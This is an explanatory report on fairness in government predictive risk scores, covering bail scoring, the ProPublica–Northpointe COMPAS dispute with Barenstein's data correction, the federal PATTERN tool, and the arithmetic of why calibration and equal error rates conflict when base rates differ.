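# Bias and fairness in government predictive analytics: the record in criminal justice, child protection, education and employment

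## How government scores work and how their mistakes are counted

Predictive analytics in government means using records of past cases to estimate how likely an event is in a new case. Courts estimate whether a defendant will come back for trial. Child-abuse hotlines estimate which reports concern a child in danger, schools estimate which pupils will drop out, and job centers estimate who will still be out of work months later. An official usually receives the estimate as a score and decides what to do about it.

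Most complaints that these scores are biased concern a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex, nationality, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Checking such a complaint takes some arithmetic and careful definitions, because "the score is wrong more often for this group" can mean several things, and some can be true while others are false.

Governments already use such scores routinely. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah all use one bail score statewide, the Public Safety Assessment, and courts across the United States complete hundreds of thousands of these assessments a year, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. Pennsylvania and Virginia let judges consult risk scores in sentencing, as Chouldechova noted in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Child-protection caseworkers discuss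 scores when deciding whether to intervene in a family. Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of those discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* Police searches that compare a photograph with a gallery of faces also belong in this group, though they identify a person rather than forecast an event. The European Union's AI Act treats many of these uses as high-risk. The areas it covers include biometrics, education, employment, public benefits and law enforcement, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

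*Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) links agencies' interest in scores to local governments that are short of money and must make highly visible decisions that the public can trace to a single office or person.

### From old records to a judge's decision

Police arrest a hypothetical 21-year-old man for theft in a county that uses the Public Safety Assessment. He already has a pending charge and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court date last year.

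Work on his score began long before his arrest, when researchers collected about 750,000 past cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and looked for the facts that best predicted three events during release: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offense. Each is a recorded outcome, meaning the event that a system's designers set out to predict, as it appears in the data. Under the definitions in the same organization's *How the PSA Works*, a citation or a summons counts as an arrest, and a missed hearing counts only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. So the score partly predicts what police and courts will do, and a crime that never leads to an arrest is not counted.

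Choosing which outcome a score predicts is a policy decision. Levy and colleagues describe a tool in Santa Clara County, California, that predicts which homeless people will cost public services the most in the coming year, so that the county can house them first. High cost may well go with high need, but a young person who costs little now could rank low even though they may cost and suffer a great deal over the long term.

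The bail score uses nine facts about age, the current charge and the person's record. It does not use race, ethnicity or geography, according to Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*. The score can be worked out by hand from the points tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). On the new-arrest scale, the defendant gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed hearing. The total of 7 points converts to a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. A 23-year-old man with the same record would have 5 points and a score of 4.

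For violent arrests, the tool gives a yes-or-no flag. The threshold, the score at or above which a person is flagged, is 4. The defendant has 2 points on this scale, one for the pending charge and one for the earlier conviction. If the police had arrested him for a violent offense instead of theft, he would have had 2 more points and been flagged.

The judge then decides whether to release the person and under what conditions. Local officials draw up a grid that matches each combination of scores with a suggested level of supervision, so a score of 5 can lead to monthly phone calls in one county and an electronic monitor in another. The grid applies only to people the judge has decided to release. The judge also hears from the prosecution and the defense and can consider the charge itself, which matters because someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very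 low. Many jurisdictions add guidance for that situation, according to the organization's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*.

Another selection happens earlier, when an officer decides whether to make an arrest. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) warn in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a score can pass every fairness test among the people it is applied to even if the process that selected them was unfair. All the measures below have this limit.

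### A table of 1,000 people

Suppose a court scores 1,000 defendants as low, middle or high and flags the high scorers. Suppose also that it releases all 1,000 defendants, since a court cannot observe what the people it detains would have done if released. Half the defendants belong to group A and half to group B, which might be two races, or men and women.

| Score | Group A: people | Group A: with a new arrest | Group B: people | Group B: with a new arrest |
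|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 180 | 18 | 350 | 35 |
| Middle | 140 | 56 | 50 | 20 |
| High (flagged) | 180 | 126 | 100 | 70 |
| All | 500 | 200 | 500 | 125 |

The base rate is the share of a group with the recorded outcome. It is 40% in group A (200 of 500 people) and 25% in group B (125 of 500).

In group A the court flagged 180 people, of whom 126 had a new arrest and 54 did not. Those 54 are the false positives, or false alarms. Much of the argument over these systems is about what to divide such counts by. The false positive rate divides the false positives by everyone for whom the outcome did not occur, which in group A is 54 out of 300, or 18%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome occurred, here 126 out of 180, or 70%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who were not flagged, or the misses. In group A, 18 low scorers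 and 56 middle scorers had a new arrest without a flag, so the rate is 74 out of 200, or 37%.

In group B, 100 people are flagged, 70 with a new arrest and 30 without. The false positive rate is 30 out of 375, or 8%. The positive predictive value is 70 out of 100, again 70%. The false negative rate is 55 (35 plus 20) out of 125, or 44%.

A score can be compared across groups by its error-rate balance and its calibration. Error-rate balance, which computer scientists often call "equalized odds", holds when the false positive and false negative rates are equal across groups. This score does not have it, since the false positive rate is 18% in group A and 8% in group B, and the false negative rate is 37% in group A and 44% in group B. Calibration holds when people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. This score is exactly calibrated: in both groups,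 the chance of a new arrest is 10% for a low score (18 of 180 people in group A and 35 of 350 in group B), 40% for a middle score and 70% for a high score. The dispute over COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending, centered on this combination of calibration and unequal error rates.

How much worse group A fares depends on how the mistakes are counted. It has 54 false alarms to group B's 30, or 1.8 times as many. Among people who were not arrested, its members were 2.25 times as likely to have been flagged. Among flagged people, 30% in each group were flagged in error. *Bias and Fairness*, by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, sets out several such readings of "wrongly denied bail" and notes that they cannot all hold at once. The denominators are easy to mix up. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, *Algorithmic Fairness*, defines the false positive rate as false alarms divided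 by all the people flagged, which would make it 30% for both groups and hide the gap.

In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) use the term "conditional use error" for how often a given prediction turns out to be wrong, because a judge using a score knows the prediction but not the outcome. A defendant who will not go on to commit a crime has more reason to ask how often people like him are flagged as high risk.

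One high scorer who is not arrested again does not show that the score was a mistake. A high score in this table means a 70% chance of a new arrest, so if the forecast is good, 30 in every 100 high scorers should have none. A single face match can be judged right or wrong, because the person in the photograph either is or is not the person the software picked out.

### Where the threshold comes from

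If the court flags middle scorers as well as high scorers, the false negative rate drops to 9% in group A (18 of 200) and 28% in group B (35 of 125), while the false positive rate rises to 46% (138 of 300) and 16% (60 of 375). The positive predictive values, which were equal, now differ slightly, at 57% in group A (182 of 320) and 60% in group B (90 of 150). The score is as well calibrated as before, but the values differ because high scorers make up two thirds of the people flagged in group B and only 56% in group A. Chouldechova makes the general point that a calibrated score need not have equal positive predictive values at a given threshold.

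Capacity often determines the threshold. An agency with 280 places, for example, ranks people by score and takes the top 280. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a tool for auditing such systems, describes this as the usual arrangement in public programs.

Where capacity does not settle the threshold, it should depend on how bad each error is. If a person's chance of the outcome is *p*, a false alarm does harm *c* and a miss does harm *m*, then flagging the person has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*c* and not flagging them has an expected harm of *pm*. Flagging therefore does less expected harm when *m*/*c* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. That ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for a middle scorer with a 40% chance, and 9 for a low scorer with a 10% chance. A court that flags only high scorers is thus implicitly treating a miss as at most 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.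 If the two errors are equally bad, the rule is to flag everyone whose chance is above one half, which is the standard result in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *Classification*.

### What a complaint of bias can mean

A score may simply be wrong a lot. This one makes 84 false alarms and 129 misses, or 213 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Flagging nobody at all would make 325, so the score is an improvement, though hardly a dramatic one. (Total accuracy is a poor guide in any case. Where the event is rare, a rule that never flags anyone can be right nearly every time and still be useless.)

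A score can have equal error rates across groups and still be wrong often. For example, a court that decided whom to flag by tossing a coin would satisfy error-rate balance, because its false positive rate and false negative rate would both be about 50% in each group.

Unequal decisions are a separate issue, because they can remain even when a score makes no errors. The court flags 36% of group A and 20% of group B. A flawless score would flag exactly the people who will have a new arrest, which is 200 people (40%) in group A and 125 (25%) in group B. Lawyers speak of disparate impact when a neutral rule falls more heavily on one group, and European law calls this indirect discrimination. Whether a given disparity is unlawful depends on further legal tests.

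The person using a score can also introduce inequality. Rodolfa and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who trusts a screening model's results for women but often overrides them for men. An audit of the scores alone would not detect this difference.

### When a flag brings help

In the example so far, a flag has harmed the person flagged. Suppose instead that the same 1,000 people are students, the predicted outcome is dropping out, and each flagged student gets a tutor. The 54 students in group A and the 30 in group B who get a tutor without needing one lose very little. The harm falls on the students who drop out without ever having had a tutor, who make up 37% of group A's dropouts and 44% of group B's. The figures in the table are the same, but group B is now the disadvantaged group. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore recommend looking at false positives when the intervention punishes people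 and at false negatives when it helps them.

The rule has limits. If the school can afford only 100 tutors, at least 225 of the 325 future dropouts will go without one, so the false negative rate will be 69% or more however good the score is. Tutoring can also distort the count, because a student who graduates because of it is counted as a false positive. A program that works well will therefore make its own score look less accurate.

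Some flags bring both restrictions and help. Depending on the county, a defendant with high bail scores may get a curfew or an electronic monitor, along with reminders of court dates. In child protection, both kinds of error are serious, because a false alarm sends an investigator to a family where no child is in danger, and a miss leaves a child in a dangerous home.

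## The COMPAS dispute: unequal false alarms in predicting reoffending

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial risk assessment that judges, probation officers and parole officers consult in many parts of the United States. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, developed it. Eric Loomis, a defendant, challenged its use at sentencing before the Wisconsin Supreme Court, but the argument over its treatment of Black and white defendants comes almost entirely from Broward County, Florida, where the score mainly helped to decide whether a defendant would stay in jail until trial.

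Defendants in Broward answered the COMPAS questionnaire with pretrial staff, usually on the day they entered jail or the day after. The questionnaire has more than 130 questions, some of which staff answer from official records. Each defendant then got three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of a new offense, a new violent offense and a missed court date. Northpointe labeled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

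### ProPublica's count

In May 2016 the nonprofit news organization ProPublica published an article arguing that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. Through a public records request, ProPublica got the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial and matched them, by name and date of birth, to criminal records up to April 1, 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

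A person counted as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years of the score. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. As with the bail score, the recorded outcome is an arrest rather than a crime.

The journalists dropped people with too short a follow-up, which left 7,214 defendants. They counted a score of 5 or more as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones.

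Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%) had scored 5 or more, so the false positive rate was about twice as high for Black defendants. Among defendants with a new arrest, 461 of 966 white defendants (48%) had received a low score, compared with 532 of 1,901 Black defendants (28%).

The disparity does not depend on where ProPublica set the threshold. Counting only scores of 8 and above as flagged lowers the false positive rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but increases the ratio between them. The separate score for violence had false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. It also predicted poorly overall, since only 20% of the people it marked as medium or high risk were arrested for a violent offense in the next two years.

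### The reply from Northpointe and three criminologists

Northpointe reanalyzed the same data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the finding of racial bias. ProPublica had compared the COMPAS scores of people with the same later outcome, while Northpointe compared the later outcomes of people with similar scores. On ProPublica's own counts, 37% of the flagged Black defendants and 41% of the flagged white defendants had no new arrest, a rough equality of positive predictive values that Northpointe called "predictive parity". In the same counts, 35% of low-scoring Black defendants and 29% of low-scoring white defendants did have a new arrest. Northpointe also pointed out that total accuracy was similar for the two groups.

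Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reached the same conclusion using a standard from educational and psychological testing. By that standard, a test is biased if the same score means different things for different groups, and a difference in average scores is not by itself evidence of bias. They took 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's files and first measured how well COMPAS ranked them. A randomly chosen defendant who was arrested again had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who was not about 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white defendants, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

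They then checked calibration. In the low band, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest, compared with 56% and 53% in the medium band and 75% and 73% in the high band. Part of the gap within bands probably arises because the bands are wide and white defendants' scores, unlike Black defendants' scores, clustered toward the bottom of the scale. When Flores and colleagues used the full ten-point score in a regression that also accounted for age and sex, each extra point raised the odds of a new arrest by about 30%, and race added nothing statistically significant. If anything, the small differences suggest that COMPAS slightly underestimated Black defendants' chance of arrest.

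Larson and colleagues found that 61% of men with a high COMPAS score had a new arrest within two years, compared with 48% of women. A judge who treated a high score the same for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate scale for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### The quarrel over method

Flores and colleagues made several other criticisms, some stronger than others. One was that Northpointe built the recidivism scales for people on probation, not for defendants awaiting trial. This is a fair criticism of the county, which used the scales on pretrial defendants anyway, but it does little to weaken a study of how the scores performed as the county used them.

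Another objection was that ProPublica had reduced a three-band score to two by grouping the medium scorers with the high. Northpointe did mean the scores as probabilities, but an official has to act on them at some point on the scale, and any such decision creates false alarms. Flores and colleagues wanted to see the result with the medium scorers grouped with the low. ProPublica's method paper includes that check, and the ratio of false alarms there rises to three to one.

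Their criticism of the regressions is much stronger. ProPublica had tried to show that race mattered beyond a defendant's record by modeling the odds of scoring 5 or more, given race, age, sex, number of prior offenses, seriousness of the charge and whether police arrested the person again within two years. It reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. Flores and colleagues objected that a later arrest cannot explain an earlier score, and that if the test works, a group with more arrests should be expected to score higher.

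The real problem is that a yes-or-no outcome is a crude stand-in for risk. Two men who both avoid arrest may have had a 20% and a 60% chance of arrest beforehand, and a good score should tell them apart. The model also leaves out some factors that COMPAS uses, and any omitted factor that is more common among Black defendants will show up as an effect of race. The order of events is not the main problem, since a false positive rate is also calculated from the outcome.

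The 45% figure describes a narrow case. The coefficients that ProPublica published imply that a white man between 25 and 45 with no prior offenses, a felony charge and no later arrest had about an 18% chance of scoring 5 or more. A Black man with the same characteristics had about a 26% chance, and the 45% figure comes from comparing the two. If both men had five prior offenses, the chances would be 45% for the white man and 57% for the Black man, so the Black man would be about a quarter more likely to score 5 or more.

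ProPublica also modeled how soon people were arrested, and found that high-risk white defendants were 3.6 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 3.0. The journalists concluded that the score worked differently by race, although the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.0574). Flores and colleagues were right to call that careless in a sample of more than 10,000 people, where even trivial differences tend to be statistically significant. The gap in false positive rates does not depend on either model, because it comes from simple counting.

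### A mistake in the follow-up

For three years, researchers reused ProPublica's data without noticing that it included too many people with new arrests. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted defendants by the date of their COMPAS score and found the reason.

ProPublica's records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. A defendant scored in November 2014, for example, was followed for only about 17 months. ProPublica kept him in the data if police arrested him again during those months, but otherwise dropped him because the follow-up was too short. All 998 people in the data who were scored after April 1, 2014 had therefore been arrested again. Barenstein removed them, which left 6,216 defendants and cut the share with a new arrest from 45% to 36%.

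| | Black defendants, ProPublica's data | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, ProPublica's data | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Low scorers with a new arrest | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |

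The correction does not change ProPublica's central finding, because the false positive rate is calculated only from people without a new arrest, and the correction removed none of them. The false negative rate barely changes because the 998 extra people had much the same spread of scores as the other people with new arrests.

Correcting the data weakens Northpointe's side of the argument more, since Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had both used the faulty files without noticing the problem. Flagged defendants were considerably less likely to be arrested than either had reported. The gap between the groups' positive predictive values also grows, from four points to six. It still counts against the charge that COMPAS was harsh to Black defendants, because the Black defendants it flagged were arrested more often than the white defendants it flagged.

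### How much the score knew

The corrected figures also make COMPAS look weaker as a forecast. With the threshold at 5, it correctly classified about 66% of the 6,216 defendants. A rule that predicted no new arrest for anyone would have been right for about 64%. For white defendants, that rule would have been more accurate than COMPAS, at 70% compared with 69%. COMPAS does rank people better than chance, which the rule cannot do, but the margin is small for a questionnaire of more than 130 items.

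In a 2018 study in *Science Advances*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited people online who had no training in criminal justice. The participants read short descriptions of Broward defendants and guessed who would reoffend. Their guesses were about as accurate as COMPAS, and so was a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions. Hamilton, in the *UC Davis Law Review Online*, cites *The Atlantic*'s headline about the study, which called the algorithm "No Better at Predicting Crime than Random People".

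The company, equivant, disputed the comparison in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It objected to the description of COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, because most of the questions concern a person's needs, such as treatment, and the risk score uses only six. It also suspected that the two-question formula had been built and tested on the same data, which makes a model look better than it is. That problem matters less for a formula with two inputs and thousands of cases, which can pick up few chance patterns in the data, and it does not apply to people guessing from a description. The first objection corrects a real error, but it also makes the result less surprising, because two good inputs could plausibly come close to matching a score based on six.

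### Other tools

Before 2016, there was little research to compare with the Broward analysis. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 American risk assessments in 2013, and Desmarais told ProPublica that she could find no substantial body of research on whether the scores were racially biased. One small precedent was a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army. It covered 532 men in a work-release program who had been assessed with another commercial tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. The tool wrongly classified 43% of the Black men as high risk, compared with 28% of the white men and 25% of the Hispanic men.

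By contrast, Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp concluded from a much larger study that bias did not explain Black offenders' higher average risk scores. They examined about 34,000 federal offenders whom officers had scored with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which the federal courts developed to set levels of supervision after release. They used the same test that Flores and colleagues later applied to COMPAS, so the PCRA result supports the claim that a risk score can mean the same thing for Black and white people. However, a score can pass this test even when its false positive rates for the two groups are very unequal. The two studies were also not independent of each other or of the agency concerned, because Lowenkamp co-wrote both and worked for the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

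The best evidence from outside Broward comes from the federal prisons. The First Step Act of 2018 required the government to score prisoners' risk of reoffending and to check the scoring tool every year, including for racial and ethnic neutrality. The tool, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN), has separate scales for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days in approved programs. Those in the minimum or low band on both scales can earn five more, so a medium or high score on either scale slows a prisoner's progress toward early release.

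The most recent check is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Its consultants calculated scores for 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019 and followed them for three years. The outcome was a new arrest or a return to federal custody. These are the results for men on the general scale, counting medium and high scores as flagged:

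| Men | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value | Chance of the outcome, compared with white men with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 19% | 37% | 72% | – |
| Black | 50% | 41% | 23% | 66% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic | 42% | 23% | 39% | 66% | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American | 72% | 41% | 25% | 83% | 12.5 points higher |
| Asian | 28% | 12% | 37% | 67% | 9.3 points lower |

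Black men's false positive rate was again about twice that of white men. In Broward, defenders of COMPAS could say that a score meant roughly the same thing for both races, but the last column shows that PATTERN fails that test too. It overestimates the risk for Black men and underestimates it for Native American men. The overestimate for Black men had grown since the previous reviews.

A higher base rate cannot explain everything here either. Black women were less likely than white women to have a new arrest or return to custody (27% against 34%), yet their false positive rate was slightly higher (13% against 11%). The men's violence scale erred in the opposite direction, as Black men were about five percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to have a violent arrest.

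The Justice Department has known about the overestimate for years. After an early review found scoring and coding mistakes, it rebuilt the tool and adopted the new version in 2022, but the racial differences appeared in both versions. It then moved the boundaries between the risk bands, which reduced the tool's racial impact. The Federal Bureau of Prisons has also started work on data that would allow PATTERN to predict new convictions instead of arrests, but the National Institute of Justice could not say when those data would be ready. Annual reviews seem to have lapsed. As of January 2026, the bureau's *AG Reports on FSA* page, which lists them, had no revalidation of PATTERN later than the one from August 2024.

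Atkinson and Casagrande (2026), in *Efficiency vs. Equity*, surveyed 56 studies of risk assessment in American criminal justice published since 2015 and found that 36 of them used the COMPAS study of Broward County as evidence. By one of their counts, 44 of the 56 (42 by another) concluded that such tools do or can contribute to bias, and 32 of those 44 cited COMPAS. The apparent consensus is therefore much narrower than the number of papers suggests, because a large part of it relies on two years of scores from one county, in a dataset with a known mistake.

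### What each side had shown

ProPublica showed that in Broward County a Black defendant who was not arrested again was about twice as likely as a white one to have had a score of 5 or more. This disparity remains in the corrected data and at a higher score threshold. ProPublica's regressions did not show that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores than their chance of arrest warranted, and the calibration figures suggest that, if anything, its scores for them were slightly too low.

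Northpointe and Flores et al. had shown that a given COMPAS score meant a similar chance of arrest for Black and white defendants. They had not shown that false alarms were equally common in the two groups, and their tests were not designed to check. Scores can mean the same thing for both groups and still produce unequal false alarms because the groups' base rates differed, at 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants in the corrected data. With a gap that size, an imperfect score cannot have both the same meaning and the same error rates for each group.

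## Why different base rates produce unequal errors

Two papers written within months of ProPublica's article proved that the conflict between equal meaning and equal error rates is a matter of arithmetic. Chouldechova worked with the flags that a threshold produces, while Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, worked with the scores themselves. The conflict is older than COMPAS. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold at once.

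### Chouldechova's identity

In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, *pN* people have the recorded outcome and (1 − *p*)*N* do not. FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate and PPV is the positive predictive value.

The correct flags number *pN* × (1 − FNR), because a share FNR of the people with the outcome go unflagged. The false alarms number (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR. Among flagged people, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each correct flag. With a PPV of 70%, for example, that is three false alarms for every seven correct flags. Multiplying the correct flags by this ratio must therefore give the false alarms:

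(1 − *p*)*N* × FPR = *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*N* gives Chouldechova's identity:

**FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

The identity holds whether the flags come from software, a judge's hunches or any other method, as long as at least one flag is correct.

The base rate enters the formula as *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds of the outcome. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ by the ratio of their odds. In the table of 1,000 defendants, the odds were 2 to 3 in group A (a base rate of 40%) and 1 to 3 in group B (25%). This difference alone would double group A's false positive rate. The actual ratio was 2.25, because the score also flagged a larger share of the group A defendants who were later arrested.

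### The Broward figures

These are the identity's three factors for COMPAS, using ProPublica's original data and counting scores of 5 or more as flagged. The last column is a hypothetical case that combines the white defendants' base rate with the Black defendants' PPV and FNR.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | White defendants, with the Black group's PPV and FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*/(1 − *p*) | 0.51/0.49 = 1.04 | 0.39/0.61 = 0.64 | 0.64 |
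| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.37/0.63 = 0.59 | 0.41/0.59 = 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| False positive rate | 44% | 23% | 27% |

The first two results match ProPublica's rates of 45% and 23%, apart from rounding. In the last column, COMPAS has the same precision and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, yet its false positive rate is still 17 points lower for white defendants, solely because the base rates differ. Barenstein's corrected data, with base rates of 43% and 30%, give similar false positive rates of 44%, 23% and, in the hypothetical case, 25%.

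A court that disliked this result could equalize different quantities, but each option has a drawback. Chouldechova calculated that equalizing both false positive rates and PPV would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%. Alternatively, the court could equalize both error rates. If white defendants had the Black group's rates (an FPR of 45% and an FNR of 28%), their PPV would be 51%, against 63% for Black defendants, so a flagged white defendant would be less likely to reoffend than a flagged Black defendant.

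The one exception is a rule whose flags are all correct. The middle factor is then zero, and so is the false positive rate in both groups, whatever their base rates. Smola and Smola point out that such a rule could miss half of the future arrests in each group and still satisfy every condition in the identity. The exception is of little use in court because nobody can flag only defendants who are certain to be arrested.

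### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg and colleagues asked for three things from a score that runs from 0 to 1:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who score 0.3, 30% have the outcome, and the same goes for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

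The two balance conditions are a version of error-rate balance that uses average scores instead of counts of flagged people. By the theorem, no score can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the outcome is perfectly predictable. With perfect prediction, everyone's score is 0 or 1 and matches their outcome. With equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three conditions, but it doesn't help a judge distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

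The proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in any band add up to the number of people in that band who have the outcome. Adding up the bands, a group's scores must total *pN*. Now let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Then

(1 − *p*)*N* × *x* + *pN* × *y* = *pN*, or *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

If both balance conditions hold, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, so the same two numbers must satisfy this equation for two different values of *p*. That is possible only if prediction is perfect, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows this on a graph with *x* on one axis and 1 − *y* on the other. Each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line through the origin, with a slope set by the group's base rate. Two lines with different slopes cross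 only at the origin, where there are no errors.

The table of 1,000 defendants illustrates the theorem if its bands are treated as scores of 10%, 40% and 70%. Among people without a new arrest, the average score is 29% in group A and 17% in group B. Among people with a new arrest, it is 56% in group A and 48% in group B.

Using race as an input would not help, because Kleinberg and colleagues' result holds whatever information the score uses, including group membership. The result also applies to estimates made by people.

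### How the two results differ

The two results have different conditions, although they are often cited as one "impossibility theorem". Chouldechova's requires equal PPVs at one threshold, while the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns the whole scale and involves no threshold. A calibrated score can have unequal PPVs once a court picks a threshold, as in the table when the court also flagged middle scorers. Chouldechova's first draft, from 2016, wrongly treated equal PPVs as a consequence of calibration, and the 2017 version corrected the mistake.

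Calibration is also the more demanding condition, because it covers the people below the threshold. It therefore removes the exception for a rule whose flags are always right. If such a rule misses half of the future arrests in each of two groups with different base rates, unflagged people are more likely to be arrested in the group with the higher base rate, so the rule is not calibrated.

Smola and Smola proved a version of the theorem that requires only that a given score mean the same chance of the outcome in both groups. This version can apply to COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities. Among people with the same outcome, it requires the distribution of scores, not just the average, to match between the groups.

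### One threshold and two spreads of risk

False positive rates can differ between racial groups even when the software has not detected race. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) illustrates this with a caving trip whose organizers want to exclude anyone over six feet tall but can measure only stride length. A man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall, and the organizers exclude everyone above a certain stride. In Long's illustrative numbers, they wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 men who are short enough and 20 of the 100 women who are. The false positive rates are 50% and 20%, although the rule uses only stride length. The men's rate is higher because more men have long strides, which increases the number wrongly excluded, and because fewer men are short enough to fit, which makes the denominator smaller.

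Long concludes that with a calibrated score and one threshold, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. That is the usual pattern. In a simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which gives two groups base rates of 50% and 30%, it holds at every threshold. But it is not a law, because error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on its average. Suppose the court in the earlier example also scores a group C:

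| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers (10% chance) | 180 | 350 | 50 |
| Middle scorers (40% chance) | 140 | 50 | 400 |
| High scorers (70% chance, flagged) | 180 | 100 | 50 |
| Base rate | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 18% | 8% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 44% | 83% |

The score is exactly calibrated for all three groups. Groups A and C have the same base rate, yet group A's false positive rate is more than three times as high. Group C also has a lower false positive rate than group B, despite its higher base rate. Group C's rate is low because the score puts most of its members in the middle band. The court may have little information that would separate them. Equal base rates therefore make equal error rates possible but do not guarantee them. In a real example, the federal prisons' PATTERN tool,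 which was not perfectly calibrated, had a slightly higher false positive rate for Black women than for white women, even though Black women had a lower base rate.

### What remains possible

The theorem rules out one combination of properties but leaves many others possible. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examines seven common fairness measures and finds 12 combinations, seven pairs and five triples, that can be satisfied together but not if any of the other measures is added.

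**Different thresholds.** The simplest way to bring false positive rates closer together is to give each group its own threshold. If the court flags only high scorers in group A but both middle and high scorers in group B, the false positive rates are 18% and 16% instead of 18% and 8%. This flags 50 more members of group B, 30 of whom would not have had a new arrest. These 50 people have a 40% chance of a new arrest, but the court does not flag people in group A with the same chance. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published a method in 2016 that equalizes both error rates by setting each group's threshold partly at random.

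Pleiss and colleagues proved that a calibrated score can satisfy at most one of the two balance conditions. To give people with a new arrest the same average score in groups A and B, the court would have to replace the scores of nearly half of group A, chosen at random, with the group's average of 40%. People with a new arrest would then average 48% in both groups. But the average for people without a new arrest would rise from 29% to 34% in group A while staying at 17% in group B, which would widen that gap.

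These scores cannot be adjusted to give both groups the same average among people without a new arrest and still be calibrated. Group B's average would have to rise to 29%, but the highest average a calibrated score can give its members without a new arrest is the group's base rate, 25%. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to equalize false positives in the COMPAS data.

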